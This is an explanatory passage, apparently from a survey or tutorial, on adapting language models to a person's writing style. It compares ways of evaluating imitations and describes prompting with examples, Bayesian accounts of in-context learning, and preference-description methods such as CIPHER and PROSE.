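| Component | What the draft does | Score |
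| --- | --- | --- |
| No greeting | Opens with "Hello" | −2 |
| Under 80 words | Has 45 words | +2 |
| Ends with "Cheers" | Ends with "Cheers" | +2 |
| Jokes only with people she knows well | Jokes with a stranger | −2 |

The average is 0. To fix the draft, Maya would delete "Hello" and the nine words about the gym, which is an edit distance of 10 if each word counts as one token. If the draft's only fault had been ending with "Regards", the component score and the edit distance would both be 1.

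Now suppose Maya had written her own version without seeing the draft: "We have to move the public meeting to 19 March. Can you keep the same delivery and collection times?" Almost any draft would have a large edit distance from hers, even one with a perfect component score.

The component score also has weaknesses. It gives every component equal weight, though Maya would probably be more embarrassed by the joke than by the greeting. It can also be ambiguous: if the draft had contained no joke, one judge might give the last component +2 for following the rule, and another might give it 0 because the email doesn't show what the model would do with a friend. And because the draft is only 45 words long, it can't show whether the model has learned a limit of 80 words or 60.

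### Comparing new texts with a real author's

Real people rarely have a complete list of their preferences to score against, so researchers usually withhold some of a person's writing from the model and measure how closely the generated text resembles it.

Before using their four measures on models' imitations, Wang and colleagues tried each one on text that their 400 authors had written themselves.

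| Measure | Correct on the authors' own texts | What it can confuse with personal style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution (top five guesses) | 80–96% | Subject matter |
| Verification | 88–91% | Subject matter |
| Style match | 69–82% | Probably length |
| AI detection | 99–100% | Which model wrote the text |

Subject matter is the most serious problem. When models wrote news articles from a summary alone, with no examples of the journalist's writing, the attribution software still had the right journalist in its top five 84–88% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among 50 journalists. It could do this because the summaries contained the journalists' usual subjects. The verification software accepted at least 93% of the same articles, probably for a similar reason, since it compared each one with the real article that the summary came from.

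A high attribution score means little without the score for texts written with no examples. Five examples raised GPT-4o's score by 31 points for emails but only 3 points for news, from 84% to 87%, even though the resulting score was much higher for news.

A model's score also needs to be compared with the score for the person's own writing. In news, a journalist's real articles matched that journalist's style best only 69% of the time, so a model that reaches 60% is closer to the practical limit than it appears.

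AI detection measures whether text looks human-written, not whether it matches a particular person's style. With five examples, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote emails that the attribution software matched to the right person equally often. But the detector, GPTZero, classified 17% of GPT-4o's emails as human-written and 54% of Gemini's. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector is better at recognising text from GPT models. If so, switching to another company's model could make the imitation appear better even if it hadn't improved.

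Different measures can move in opposite directions. Choosing examples similar in length to the new text lowered the style match for both emails and forum posts. For forum posts, the match fell from 72% to 57%, but the share taken for human writing rose from 11% to 52%. Reporting only one of these measures would make the change look like either a clear failure or a large success.

Wang and colleagues used word-overlap scores, such as ROUGE and METEOR, to check that models had kept to the content. Patel and colleagues' results with relevant examples suggested that these scores measure style poorly. They also penalise an excellent imitation that uses different words.

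### Language models as judges

Many studies use a language model as a judge because it can read a text as a whole and compare its tone with a person's writing. Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-4 a text by an author and two model-written candidates, and asked which candidate was more similar to the author's text. They repeated each comparison with the candidates in the opposite order and averaged the results to cancel out any tendency to pick the first one.

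Swapping the order doesn't correct for judges that favour their own writing. Shaikh and colleagues noticed this bias more in the Turbo versions of GPT-4, so they used an older version, from June 2023, though some bias may have remained. On emails and blog posts, the GPT-4 judge gave GPT-4 with examples a win rate of 64%, compared with 57% for a smaller model fine-tuned on the same examples. When 16 people judged emails for their own tasks, the fine-tuned model was slightly ahead, 56% to 52%. The tasks and the number of examples differed, and 16 people are too few to be confident in a gap of that size, but the reversal is consistent with self-preference.

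Judges can also disagree widely about what counts as satisfying a preference. IBA-Bench breaks each user's hidden preferences into separate requirements, and a judge marks whether each one is met. Song and colleagues had three models judge the same outputs from DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Judge | Score for all tasks | Score for writing and design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.0 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.1 | 69.4 |
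| Qwen3-4B | 73.7 | 80.3 |

Neither self-preference nor random variation explains these differences. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave its own outputs lower scores than any other judge did. Qwen3-4B judged everything five times, and its overall score for DeepSeek-V3.2 had a standard deviation of only 0.24. A judge can give nearly the same score every time and still differ greatly from another judge or the user.

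The choice of judge can also change which system scores higher. In writing and design, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an existing system called Hermes Agent 82.1 and the best version of Song and colleagues' system 78.4. The two Qwen judges each put Song and colleagues' system more than 9 points ahead. The main results average the scores across judges, so they don't show this disagreement.

Changing preferences make judging harder because the correct answer depends on the date. In one IBA-Bench writing task, the user had recently started to prefer opening with a personal story, but the model followed the old preference and opened with a viewpoint. A judge with an outdated description of the user's preferences would have marked that opening as correct. All the models in the benchmark did better on stable preferences than on changing ones. Real people may not signal a change as clearly as these simulated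 users do.

### Simulated users and real people

Gröner and Chiou ran much the same experiment with simulated users and with people. Both groups revised summaries of short Wikipedia articles for a particular audience. GPT-4o wrote the summaries in one of three ways. The baseline didn't use earlier revisions. The second method put the last five pairs of original and revised summaries in the prompt. The third, called rolling preferences, kept a written list of inferred preferences and updated it after each revision.

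In the simulation, GPT-4o also acted as the user, across 20 articles and four audiences. Both learning methods beat the baseline after one revision but did not improve further.

The human version used ten articles and two of the audiences, children watching television and busy managers. Participants rated each summary from 0 to 100 for how well it suited the audience, then edited it. The summaries improved significantly only with rolling preferences, and the researchers didn't trust that result. Everyone left in that group seemed to have cut sentences with little or no rephrasing. Rolling preferences also took longer to load, which may have driven away the participants who cared most about the task. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither learning method had helped, which contradicts the simulation's result.

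The simulated users were probably easier to learn from because they edited so differently from people. Summaries revised for children averaged 157 tokens when GPT-4o was the user and 88 when people were. GPT-4o's versions also had less varied vocabulary and were easier to read by a standard formula. People often deleted material and left the rest alone, while GPT-4o rewrote more extensively and in a more consistent, exaggerated style. It also rewrote summaries that needed no changes unless it was first asked, as in PRELUDE, whether the summary was already suitable.

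The study also compared the automatic measures with participants' ratings of the original summaries. The BERTScore between the original and edited summaries had a correlation of only 0.37 with these ratings, so it accounted for about 14% of their variation. Edit distance did no better, with a correlation of −0.32. The two measures had a correlation of −0.92 with each other, so reporting both adds little. One likely reason for the weak correlations with ratings is that people leave a summary unedited when they want to finish, as well as when they like it.

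The human results are fragile, however. Of the 76 people recruited, 64 finished. Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who didn't edit the first summary, leaving 30 in groups of 8 to 13. Some of those 16 may have been satisfied with the summary as it was. Including them didn't change which method improved, and it raised the correlation between BERTScore and ratings to 0.49. The sessions averaged 28 minutes, and the researchers saw signs of fatigue in the rolling-preferences group, though people in the baseline group didn't edit less towards the end. The researchers also told participants not to spend too long on each summary.

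Participants were writing for an assigned audience, so the study doesn't show how well the methods would learn someone's own taste. It gives good reason to doubt the size of improvements measured with simulated users, but it's too small to show that the methods don't work for people. Simulations are still useful for ruling out methods that fail even when the user is consistent and never tires.

### A test with ten texts

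Someone with ten of their own emails can run a reasonable test without special software. Because the preference is their own, they can judge the results themselves, which avoids most of the problems above.

1. Divide the emails into five pairs. Hide one pair, give the method the other eight emails, and repeat until every pair has been hidden once. If the method will normally have only four examples, give it four of the eight.
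2. For each hidden email, write a brief with the facts, the recipient and how well the writer knows them. Leave out anything about style, and avoid phrases from the original.
3. Have the same model write two drafts from each brief, one using the method and one with no examples. A third draft, based on another person's emails, would show whether any human examples would have helped as much.
4. Mix up the drafts, remove the labels, and have the writer choose the one they would rather send. If the method made no difference, it would beat the draft without examples at least nine times out of ten only about 1% of the time, and at least eight times about 5% of the time. Seven wins are weak evidence. These figures are approximate, because the rounds share examples.
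5. Score the components that the writer can name, from −2 to +2. Count words and check greetings and sign-offs directly, since they don't require a judge. Add a few new tasks for rules that the ten emails don't test, such as a complaint to a landlord.
6. If the method produces a description, have the writer mark each line as right, wrong or irrelevant. Do this after step 4, so that reading the description doesn't influence the choice of drafts.

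A language model can make the comparisons if there are too many for the writer, but it needs to be tested first. In the test, the model is given one of the writer's emails, followed by another by the same writer and one by someone else on a similar subject, and has to pick the writer's. It does this with the pair in both orders. If it often picks the wrong email, its judgments of the drafts aren't very reliable. It should also come from a different company than the model that wrote the drafts.

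Anyone who adjusts the method after seeing the results will need new emails for the next test, because the adjusted method may fit these ten better than the writer's other emails.

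## Putting the examples in the prompt

The simplest way to use Maya's four emails is to paste them into the prompt above each new task. This requires no training, and it works with any model that follows instructions, including commercial ones whose weights users can't change.

### Writing the prompt

Maya, or a program working for her, can build the prompt in four steps.

1. Write out each example as a task followed by the email Maya wrote for it, and note how well she knows the recipient.
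2. Add the new task in the same format, with all the facts the email needs.
3. Ask for an email in the same manner as the examples.
4. Tell the model not to copy from the examples and to return only the email.

For the message to the supplier about the moved meeting, the prompt could look like this:

```
Below are four emails by Maya, each with the task it was for.

EXAMPLE 1
Task: Tell Tom the report will be late. Maya knows Tom well.
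Email: The quarterly report will reach you on Thursday, not
Tuesday. Two of the regional totals were wrong and I had to redo
them. The spreadsheet and I are no longer on speaking terms. If
you need the headline figures sooner, I can send them tomorrow
morning. Cheers

EXAMPLES 2 TO 4
(the other three tasks and emails, in the same format)

NEW TASK
Tell the chair supplier that the public meeting has moved from
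12 March to 19 March. Ask for the same delivery and collection
times. Maya has never met the supplier.

Write this email in the same manner as the examples. Take facts
only from the new task, and don't reuse sentences from the
examples. Return only the email.
```

Shaikh and colleagues paired each text with its task in this way, while Wang and colleagues gave their models only the writing samples. Including the tasks helps little with a habit Maya follows everywhere, such as leaving out the greeting, but it matters for her jokes, which depend on the recipient.

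Wang and colleagues' prompt also gave the approximate number of words to write. That makes the comparison of styles fairer, but it means their results can't show whether a model would learn a length limit like Maya's.

Longer instructions don't seem to help much. Gupta and Ishihara compared a minimal request with a detailed one that explained which features of style to imitate and strongly forbade copying. The share of reviews that passed as the author's rose from 29% to 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 3% to 0% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The ban on copying worked for some models. Grok's exact matches with the sample reviews fell from 38 sentences to 2, but Gemini still copied heavily. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar ban in its prompt for imitating authors.

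Telling the model what to avoid can make the results worse. When Shaikh and colleagues added "Do not generate output that is GPT-like" to their prompt, the win rate of prompting with examples fell by 4 percentage points. They don't explain the drop, but perhaps the model moved away from its default style in a direction the author wouldn't choose, because the instruction didn't offer a replacement. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) tried a more specific version, adding posts by three other bloggers as styles to avoid, along with statistics such as average sentence length. The results were no better than with the target blogger's posts alone.

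Giving the model the opening of the new text had a clearer effect, though only on some measures. Wang and colleagues gave the model the five examples plus the first 50 words of the real text, or its first fifth if that was shorter, and scored only what the model wrote after that. The AI detector classified 47% of emails as human, up from 37%, and 22% of blogs, up from 9%. But the share of emails attributed to the right author fell from 69% to 61%, so the emails seemed more human but not more like that person's. Maya could still try typing her own first sentence, which would at least determine whether the text starts with a greeting.

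### What the model does with the examples

The model treats the examples as earlier text and predicts the next word as usual. It uses them through attention, which *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) writes as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. For each new word, the model compares a set of numbers for the current position (Q) with a set for each earlier position (K), turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the information stored at those positions (V). Four emails that start with the main point can therefore make "We" more probable than "Dear" at the start of a fifth.

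Attention explains how the emails can affect the output, but not why a model trained to predict text should infer anything from them. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) suggests that this ability comes from the coherence of the training documents. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so predicting its later words well requires inferring both from the earlier ones. A prompt full of examples resembles such a document. The model infers what the examples have in common, which the paper calls a latent concept, and continues in the same way.

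If the latent concept is a description d of Maya's preferences, the account says that

p(y | x, examples) = Σ p(y | x, d) × P(d | examples),

where the sum runs over every candidate description. The model never has to settle on one of them. Suppose that after the four emails it gives a probability of 0.5 to "jokes only with people she knows well", 0.3 to "jokes when letting someone down" and 0.2 to "jokes whenever one occurs to her". Suppose also that the last rule would produce a joke in half of all apologies. The probability of a joke in an apology to a stranger is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The same prompt could therefore produce one apology without a joke and another with one.

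Xie and colleagues tested their account by training small models on artificial documents built around hidden concepts. The models learned from examples in their prompts, which shows that coherent training documents can be enough to produce this ability, but not that large models handle emails the same way. The small models also departed from the simple version of Bayes' rule used here. The order of the examples affected their accuracy, but under that rule order shouldn't matter, because multiplying the same probabilities in any order gives the same answer. In some cases the models did better with no examples than with some.

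Other researchers have proposed a different mechanism, recounted in *The Bayesian Reflex*, in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can in principle carry out gradient-based learning as they read a prompt. They would fit a temporary predictor to the examples in small steps, much as training adjusts the network's weights. This may be compatible with the Bayesian account, since small steps can approximate a Bayesian answer. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of such explanations, also describes attempts to free the Bayesian account from its restrictive assumptions. One of them shows that, for an idealised model, the error is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of possible sources of the text and τ is the length of the prompt.

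On the Bayesian account, the prior reflects the training data, which may favour people who have published a lot. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who wrote a text, without giving them other samples to compare. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right name for fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know. For a prolific blogger, a few examples may only need to point the model to a style already in its training data. Maya's emails are private, so the model has to piece together her style from other people's writing habits.

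### Why the default style resists the examples

The training that follows pretraining makes some responses more probable than others. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of one common method as

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)).

Here r is the reward that training assigns to a response based on general preferences rather than Maya's, and β sets how strongly training favours higher-reward responses. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(β × the difference in reward).

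Suppose raters prefer emails with a greeting, and training multiplies the odds of a greeting by 20. If the pretrained model greeted people in 50% of emails without examples and 10% after reading Maya's, the trained model would do so in 95% and 69%. Maya's examples still have an effect, but most of her drafts now open with a greeting she doesn't want. This example uses invented numbers and the assumption that training rewards greetings whatever the prompt contains. A developer could avoid the problem by rewarding the model for following examples.

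Dierking and colleagues saw something similar when they trained three models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every neutral question. With further training, they increasingly chose it even when told to answer from the other side. In most of these failures, the models could no longer tell which answer matched the requested side. Training them only to recognise the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved their default preference for the trained side. The experiment used written instructions about values, so it's only indirect evidence about learning a writing style from examples.

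*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) provides closer evidence, although its tasks go well beyond writing. It compares pretrained models with versions trained to follow instructions, on tasks that require adapting to examples in the prompt. The instruction-trained versions were worse at adapting, though they could still use examples to help with ordinary tasks.

Using a model without instruction training isn't a good solution, at least for a small model. Shaikh and colleagues put the examples in the prompt of the pretrained version of Mistral 7B, and its texts won only 9.4% of comparisons with DITTO's. The instruction-trained version did better. The researchers suspect that a handful of examples is too few for a model to learn both how to follow instructions and how the person writes.

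The resistance is probably stronger the further the person's style is from the model's default. In *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, Kim and Jurgens (2026) had three small models answer questions from public forums in many styles. The models' default answers resembled those written when they were told to use only professional language, while people's answers were closer to those written in "short, punchy words". The examples may therefore need to change the model's style less for a formal writer than for a casual one.

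Current models still have distinctive default writing styles. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could identify the developer behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those models weren't imitating anyone, so the result doesn't show how much of the default style would remain with someone's emails in the prompt.

### Four hundred everyday authors

Wang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests of prompting with examples. They used writing by 150 Enron employees, 50 journalists, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers, 400 people in all. They tested six models, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote about 40,000 texts from five random samples and a summary.

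Four of the models, all except DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, also wrote from the summary alone. The table gives average percentages for these four, first without examples and then with five.

| Genre | Verification | Attribution (top five) | Taken for human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 94 → 96 | 86 → 90 | 0 → 13 |
| Emails | 85 → 96 | 28 → 60 | 1 → 32 |
| Forums | 53 → 61 | 19 → 30 | 2 → 9 |
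| Blogs | 9 → 19 | 18 → 40 | 1 → 7 |

Examples improved results on every measure in every genre. Attribution improved for every author, and the measured style of the texts moved significantly closer to the author's. When given examples, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick performed much like the other four models. Across all six, verification was 96–97% for emails and 17–21% for blogs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate personal style in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. But even without examples of the author's writing, the verification software accepted 85% of emails and only 9% of blog posts, and adding examples raised both rates by about 10 points. Most of the gap therefore comes from something other than how well the models imitate style. A likely cause is subject matter, which already identifies the journalists.

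Measured by attribution, however, examples helped about twice as much for blogs as for forums. By that measure, the models learned a fair amount from the bloggers' samples. But the models' posts weren't convincing imitations. The verification software rejected four-fifths of them, and that's unlikely to be just because blogs are hard to judge, since the software was right about 91% of pairs of real blog posts.

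The averages in the last column don't show the large difference between the GPT and Google models, which may come partly from the detector. With examples, the two GPT models stayed below 1% outside email, while the two Google models reached 8–31%.

Wang and colleagues excluded texts shorter than 100 words, so their study would have left out Maya's emails. The emails they included averaged 309 words, so five of them gave a model about 1,500 words to learn from, compared with 170 words in Maya's four.

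### Newer models

Tests of more recent models have produced conflicting results, even though three of them used the same software, LUAR, to score how similar two texts are in style. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, two reviews by the same person were an average distance of 0.20 apart, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. When models imitated a person's reviews from three samples, the distance from that person's own reviews was 0.30 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.45 for GPT-5.2. Only Gemini's imitations were closer to the author's reviews than a stranger's were, and they contained copied sentences.

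Sawant found the same pattern with 50 bloggers and a much smaller model, Qwen 3 32B. The scores here measure similarity, so higher is better. Five sample posts raised the score from 0.484 to 0.508, compared with 0.626 for posts by two different bloggers and 0.756 for posts by the same one. Still, a pair of generated posts aimed at the same blogger scored as more alike than a pair aimed at different bloggers about 92% of the time, although shared subjects may account for part of that. The model seems to have varied its style from one blogger to another, but its own style remained recognisable.

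Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, report much better results with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the data from Baumler and colleagues' editing study, in which each participant also wrote two texts unaided. The new models received one of these as their only example and wrote their own versions of the 324 texts that the participants had produced by editing. Maier and colleagues then measured how similar each version was to the person's other unaided text.

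| Text | Similarity to the person's unaided writing |
| --- | --- |
| o4-mini's draft | 0.498 |
| The draft after the person edited it | 0.546 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with one example | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 with one example | 0.649 |
| The person's other unaided text | 0.701 |

The two models closed 71–75% of the gap between o4-mini's drafts and the person's own writing, while the participants' edits closed 24%. The models' texts were also closer to the person's own writing than the edited texts were on more than three-quarters of the tasks, and on average in all eight kinds of writing, from apologies to wedding vows. These texts are about 150 words long, so they are closer in length to Maya's emails than 700-word reviews are.

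The comparison lacks two controls that would show how much the example contributed. The new models wrote no drafts without the example, so some of their improvement over o4-mini may come from a more natural default style. Maier and colleagues also didn't include another participant's unaided text. In the other two studies, most imitations fell short of strangers' writing, and a score of 0.649 might fall short here too. The result suggests that someone using a 2026 model would get closer to their own style by supplying one example than by editing an older model's draft, but it doesn't establish that the model has learned what distinguishes that person from other people.

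### Costs and benefits

The model has to process the examples again for every new text. This hardly matters for Maya's 170 words, but Gupta and Ishihara's three reviews came to about 2,100 words each time, which is a lot of extra processing for a service with many users. More elaborate methods require even more. Wang and colleagues left out approaches such as Trial-Error-Explain, which adds the model's own failed drafts to the prompt, because repeated queries take time and money.

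A more serious drawback is that Maya can't find and delete a wrong rule, such as naming a day in every email. She could ask the model which rules it followed, but its answer would also be generated text and might not match what shaped the email. Her best options are to add an example email that names no day or to state the correction in the prompt.

On the other hand, any change to the examples takes effect immediately. If Maya moves to a more formal company, she can replace the old emails and get different drafts. She can also use the same prompt with another company's model on the day it comes out, whereas an adapter only works with the model it was trained for.

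Some products offer settings instead of asking for examples. Wang and colleagues mention that in 2025 Claude let users adjust tone, voice and formality, and they argue that a few such controls can't capture a personal style. A formality setting wouldn't make a model joke with Tom but not with the supplier. A product that accepts writing samples could do better, but it might convert them into a written description instead of putting them in the prompt. Unless the company says which it does, a user who gets poor drafts can't tell whether the model ignored the samples or followed an inaccurate description of them.

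## Writing the preference down as a description

A system can also work out Maya's preferences in advance and put them into words. A perfect description would be "No greeting. Under 80 words. End with 'Cheers'. Joke only with people you know well." For each new email, the model would receive those 15 words as an instruction, alongside the four examples or in place of them.

### Explaining each edit

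CIPHER, the method that Gao and colleagues tested on PRELUDE, learns from a user's edits to a model's drafts. It handles each new task in four steps.

1. Turn the task into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and find the earlier tasks with the most similar vectors (either one or five of them).
2. Have the language model merge the preference descriptions stored with those tasks.
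3. Write a draft, using the merged description as an instruction.
4. If the user edits the draft, ask the model which preference would explain the edit, and store the answer with the task's vector. If the user changes almost nothing, store the merged description instead.

Step 4 has an exception because a model that compares two nearly identical texts will infer that the user has no preferences, even though the draft already met the user's preferences.

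Over PRELUDE's 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER cut the simulated user's editing by 32% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with GPT-4 without any learning. Putting the five most relevant past edits in the prompt cut editing by 20% for summaries and hardly at all for emails, and used roughly three to six times as many tokens as CIPHER. Seven people compared summaries from the two methods, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs.

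CIPHER needed a separate description for each kind of task. When Gao and colleagues had the model infer a single description from all past edits, the user edited summaries 20% more than when the model had learned nothing. They suggest that a draft based on the wrong preference is further from what the user wants than a draft in the default style.

Mistakes can also persist in CIPHER's descriptions. The simulated user never asked for bullet points in summaries of research papers, but sample descriptions from rounds 20 and 193 both listed them as a preference. CIPHER has no separate step for testing preferences it inferred earlier, and if the user accepts a draft with unnecessary bullet points, it stores the same description again.

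### Drafting, comparing and revising

PROSE, from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, learns from texts that the person wrote independently. It replaces CIPHER's single guess with several attempts and tests each one by writing a draft. When the person supplies a new example, PROSE works as follows.

1. Retrieve up to three similar earlier examples, and merge the preferences inferred from them into one description.
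2. Write a draft for the new example's task, following the description.
3. Compare the draft with the person's text, and revise the description to reduce the differences. The prompt asks for instructions in the imperative and as few changes as possible.
4. Write a new draft from the revised description and compare again. Stop when the draft matches the person's text exactly, when the description no longer changes, or after five revisions.
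5. Split every version of the description into components.
6. Score each component against each earlier example, from −2 if the example strongly contradicts it to +2 if the example strongly confirms it. Drop components whose average falls below a threshold, which was between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the model.

Most of these steps come from PREDICT, the earlier method that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also tried on their grid game. They explain why descriptions are split into parts using the example "write as if the events could happen with emojis interspersed", which combines a preference for conditional expressions with one for emojis. A system that tested the whole description at once might discard both preferences because one was wrong. PREDICT stopped after three revisions. It scored 41.0% better than CIPHER on PLUME and 66.2% better than behavioural cloning in the grid game.

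### One round with Maya's emails

Suppose PROSE has already processed Maya's other three emails and now receives the one to Tom about the late report. To keep the example simple, PROSE's description of her preferences starts empty. The drafts and scores are invented.

The first draft begins "Hi Tom, I hope you're well", apologises for any inconvenience and ends "Best regards". After comparing it with Maya's email, the model writes: "Start with the main point, without a greeting. Don't apologise. End with 'Cheers'." The second draft follows these instructions but has no joke and is 70 words long. The model adds "Include a dry joke" and, because Maya's email has 47 words, "Stay under 50 words". The third draft is close enough to Maya's email that the model makes no further changes.

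PROSE then checks the five components against the other emails, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Component | Supplier | Ana | Other department | Average | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No greeting | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2.00 | Keep |
| End with "Cheers" | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2.00 | Keep |
| Under 50 words | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0.67 | Keep |
| Don't apologise | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0.67 | Keep |
| Include a dry joke | −1 | +2 | −1 | 0.00 | Drop |

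The first two results are right. The 50-word limit remains even though Maya's email to the other department has 56 words, because an average can hide a clear counterexample. "Don't apologise" remains because she cancelled lunch without saying sorry, which may or may not reflect a preference.

The joke rule disappears. Maya does joke, but only with people she knows well, and averaging over all recipients makes this conditional preference look inconsistent. "Joke with people she knows well" would have had a better chance of surviving, but PROSE's checking prompt includes only the text of each example, not who the recipient was. PLUME avoids this problem by giving each simulated user one set of preferences for one kind of document.

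### How PROSE compares with giving examples

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME with four models from 2024, each learning from five examples per user. The table shows the average component scores, on PLUME's scale from −2 to +2. The last column rescales them so that a model with no information about the user gets 0% and one with the true preferences gets 100%.

| Method | Average score | Rescaled |
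| --- | --- | --- |
| No preferences | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER-1 (retrieves one earlier task) | 0.14 | 40% |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| In-context learning | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE and in-context learning | 1.49 | 88% |
| True preferences | 1.83 | 100% |

The researchers report that PROSE improves on CIPHER by 33%. This is the difference between the two rescaled scores: (1.07 − 0.14) / (1.83 + 1.00) ≈ 0.33. Because the original scale's zero is arbitrary, the ratio of the original scores (1.07 / 0.14 ≈ 7.6) doesn't show how many times better PROSE is.

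In the third row, CIPHER's approach with PROSE's better-worded prompts already gains 21 of the 33 points. PROSE's main new ideas, the repeated drafting and the final check, add only the other 12.

The researchers also removed parts of PROSE to see what each contributed.

| Version of PROSE | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Infers from the person's text alone | 0.65 |
| Also compares it with one draft | 0.76 |
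| Revises the description several times against that draft | 0.98 |
| Writes a new draft after each revision (full PROSE) | 1.07 |
| Full PROSE without the final check | 1.02 |

Making several revisions helped most, while having one draft for comparison helped only a little. Earlier evidence on comparing with a draft was also mixed. In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write rules for a larger one to follow. They compared rules inferred from the differences between a draft and the real text with rules inferred from the real text alone. GPT-4o preferred texts written with the difference-based rules 63.4% of the time, but people did so only 52.0% of the time. In 73.4% of comparisons, people also preferred the method's texts to those written with a few examples in the prompt, but the method had far more data to learn from.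 The product review dataset, for instance, averaged 1,500 texts per person.

The final check added little because most of the lines it removed had little effect on the texts. Some, such as "be concise and direct", described what the model did anyway. Others, such as "include personal details about characters", came from a single passage and didn't apply to later tasks. The check also removed at least one useful line, "use rhetorical questions sparingly", because the user asked them more often than that. Deleting only the word "sparingly" would have been better.

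PROSE's descriptions were barely closer to the true preferences than CIPHER-1's: the judge scored their similarity at 1.49 and 1.44 out of 4, respectively. Yet the texts generated from PROSE's descriptions were much better. One likely reason is that its descriptions were longer, averaging about 450 to 530 characters with GPT-4o, compared with 60 to 70 for CIPHER-1's. A longer description gives the writing model more to act on, and some of the extra lines may capture parts of a preference without naming it.

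On average, in-context learning still beat PROSE, but the gap depended heavily on the model. This table averages the scores for summaries and emails.

| Model | PROSE | In-context learning | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.67 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.19 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1.35 | 1.32 | 1.57 |

In-context learning worked about equally well with all four models, while PROSE did much better with the stronger ones. PROSE beat in-context learning only with GPT-4o, and its lead of 0.03 is too small to mean much. If the trend continued, descriptions from 2026 models could be clearly better than examples, but no one has run PROSE on those models. With the weakest model, adding a description to the examples made the results slightly worse.

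In-context learning did best with preferences that shape a whole text, such as "write in the style of a tweet". PROSE often described these indirectly, with lines such as "use 1-2 specific hashtags". PROSE did better with tone, including a preference for sharp criticism. These different strengths may be why combining the two approaches worked well.

In-context learning doesn't lead on every benchmark. On PRELUDE's summaries, it scored −0.71, almost the same as using no preferences (−0.74), while PROSE scored 1.18 and CIPHER-5 scored 0.82. The researchers don't explain why the examples helped so little there.

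In the test with 16 people, participants chose texts from PROSE combined with in-context learning over texts from in-context learning alone 69.4% of the time, and over CIPHER's texts 91.8% of the time. The test didn't compare PROSE alone with in-context learning alone, so it supports using both together but doesn't show which of the two people would choose.

While learning a description, PROSE processed about six times as many tokens as the version with a single guess and no final check. Once it had the description, it needed about a tenth as many prompt tokens for each new text as in-context learning did. This saving would matter to a company that generates thousands of texts for someone with long examples, but not to Maya.

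### Describing 28 aspects of style

PROSE leaves the model free to decide which features to describe. Patel and colleagues instead give it a form to fill in, called StylePrism, which lists 28 aspects of style in seven groups, from word choice to formatting. For each aspect, the model describes the pattern in four of the person's texts and quotes evidence. For 22 of the aspects, it also lists things to avoid. If the texts show nothing about an aspect, the model has to write "not observable from samples".

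In the full method, the model first writes a draft from the examples, without this profile. It then revises the draft to fit both the profile and the examples, scores the result on five aspects of style, and revises again to improve the weakest ones.

Patel and colleagues tested several versions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. The table averages the results over the three models and three kinds of writing.

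| What the model worked from | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Judged style (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task alone | 0.148 | 2.25 |
| Examples with a simple prompt | 0.174 | 2.46 |
| Examples with a request to work out the style first | 0.189 | 2.64 |
| Profile without examples | 0.171 | 2.66 |
| Profile and examples, with two revisions | 0.191 | 2.67 |

A single request to study the examples silently before writing raised the style score by 0.18, compared with 0.21 for the full method, which needs three more calls to the model. Someone who only wants better drafts should probably try the single request before building a profile.

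The profile without examples did worse than the full method in all 27 comparisons of word overlap, and Patel and colleagues conclude that it can't replace the examples. However, word overlap is a poor measure of style, and the judge rated the two almost equally on style. The profile scored below the single request on word choice for every model and task. It often did better on formatting, by 1.0 to 1.5 points on product reviews. Models that saw the reviews did badly on formatting, perhaps because they copied the way the prompt laid out the examples.

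This seems to conflict with PROSE, where examples conveyed structure better than descriptions did. The results may differ because StylePrism has specific entries for headings, lists and paragraphs, so the model has to record them. PROSE's model could describe hashtags without mentioning that the whole text was a tweet.

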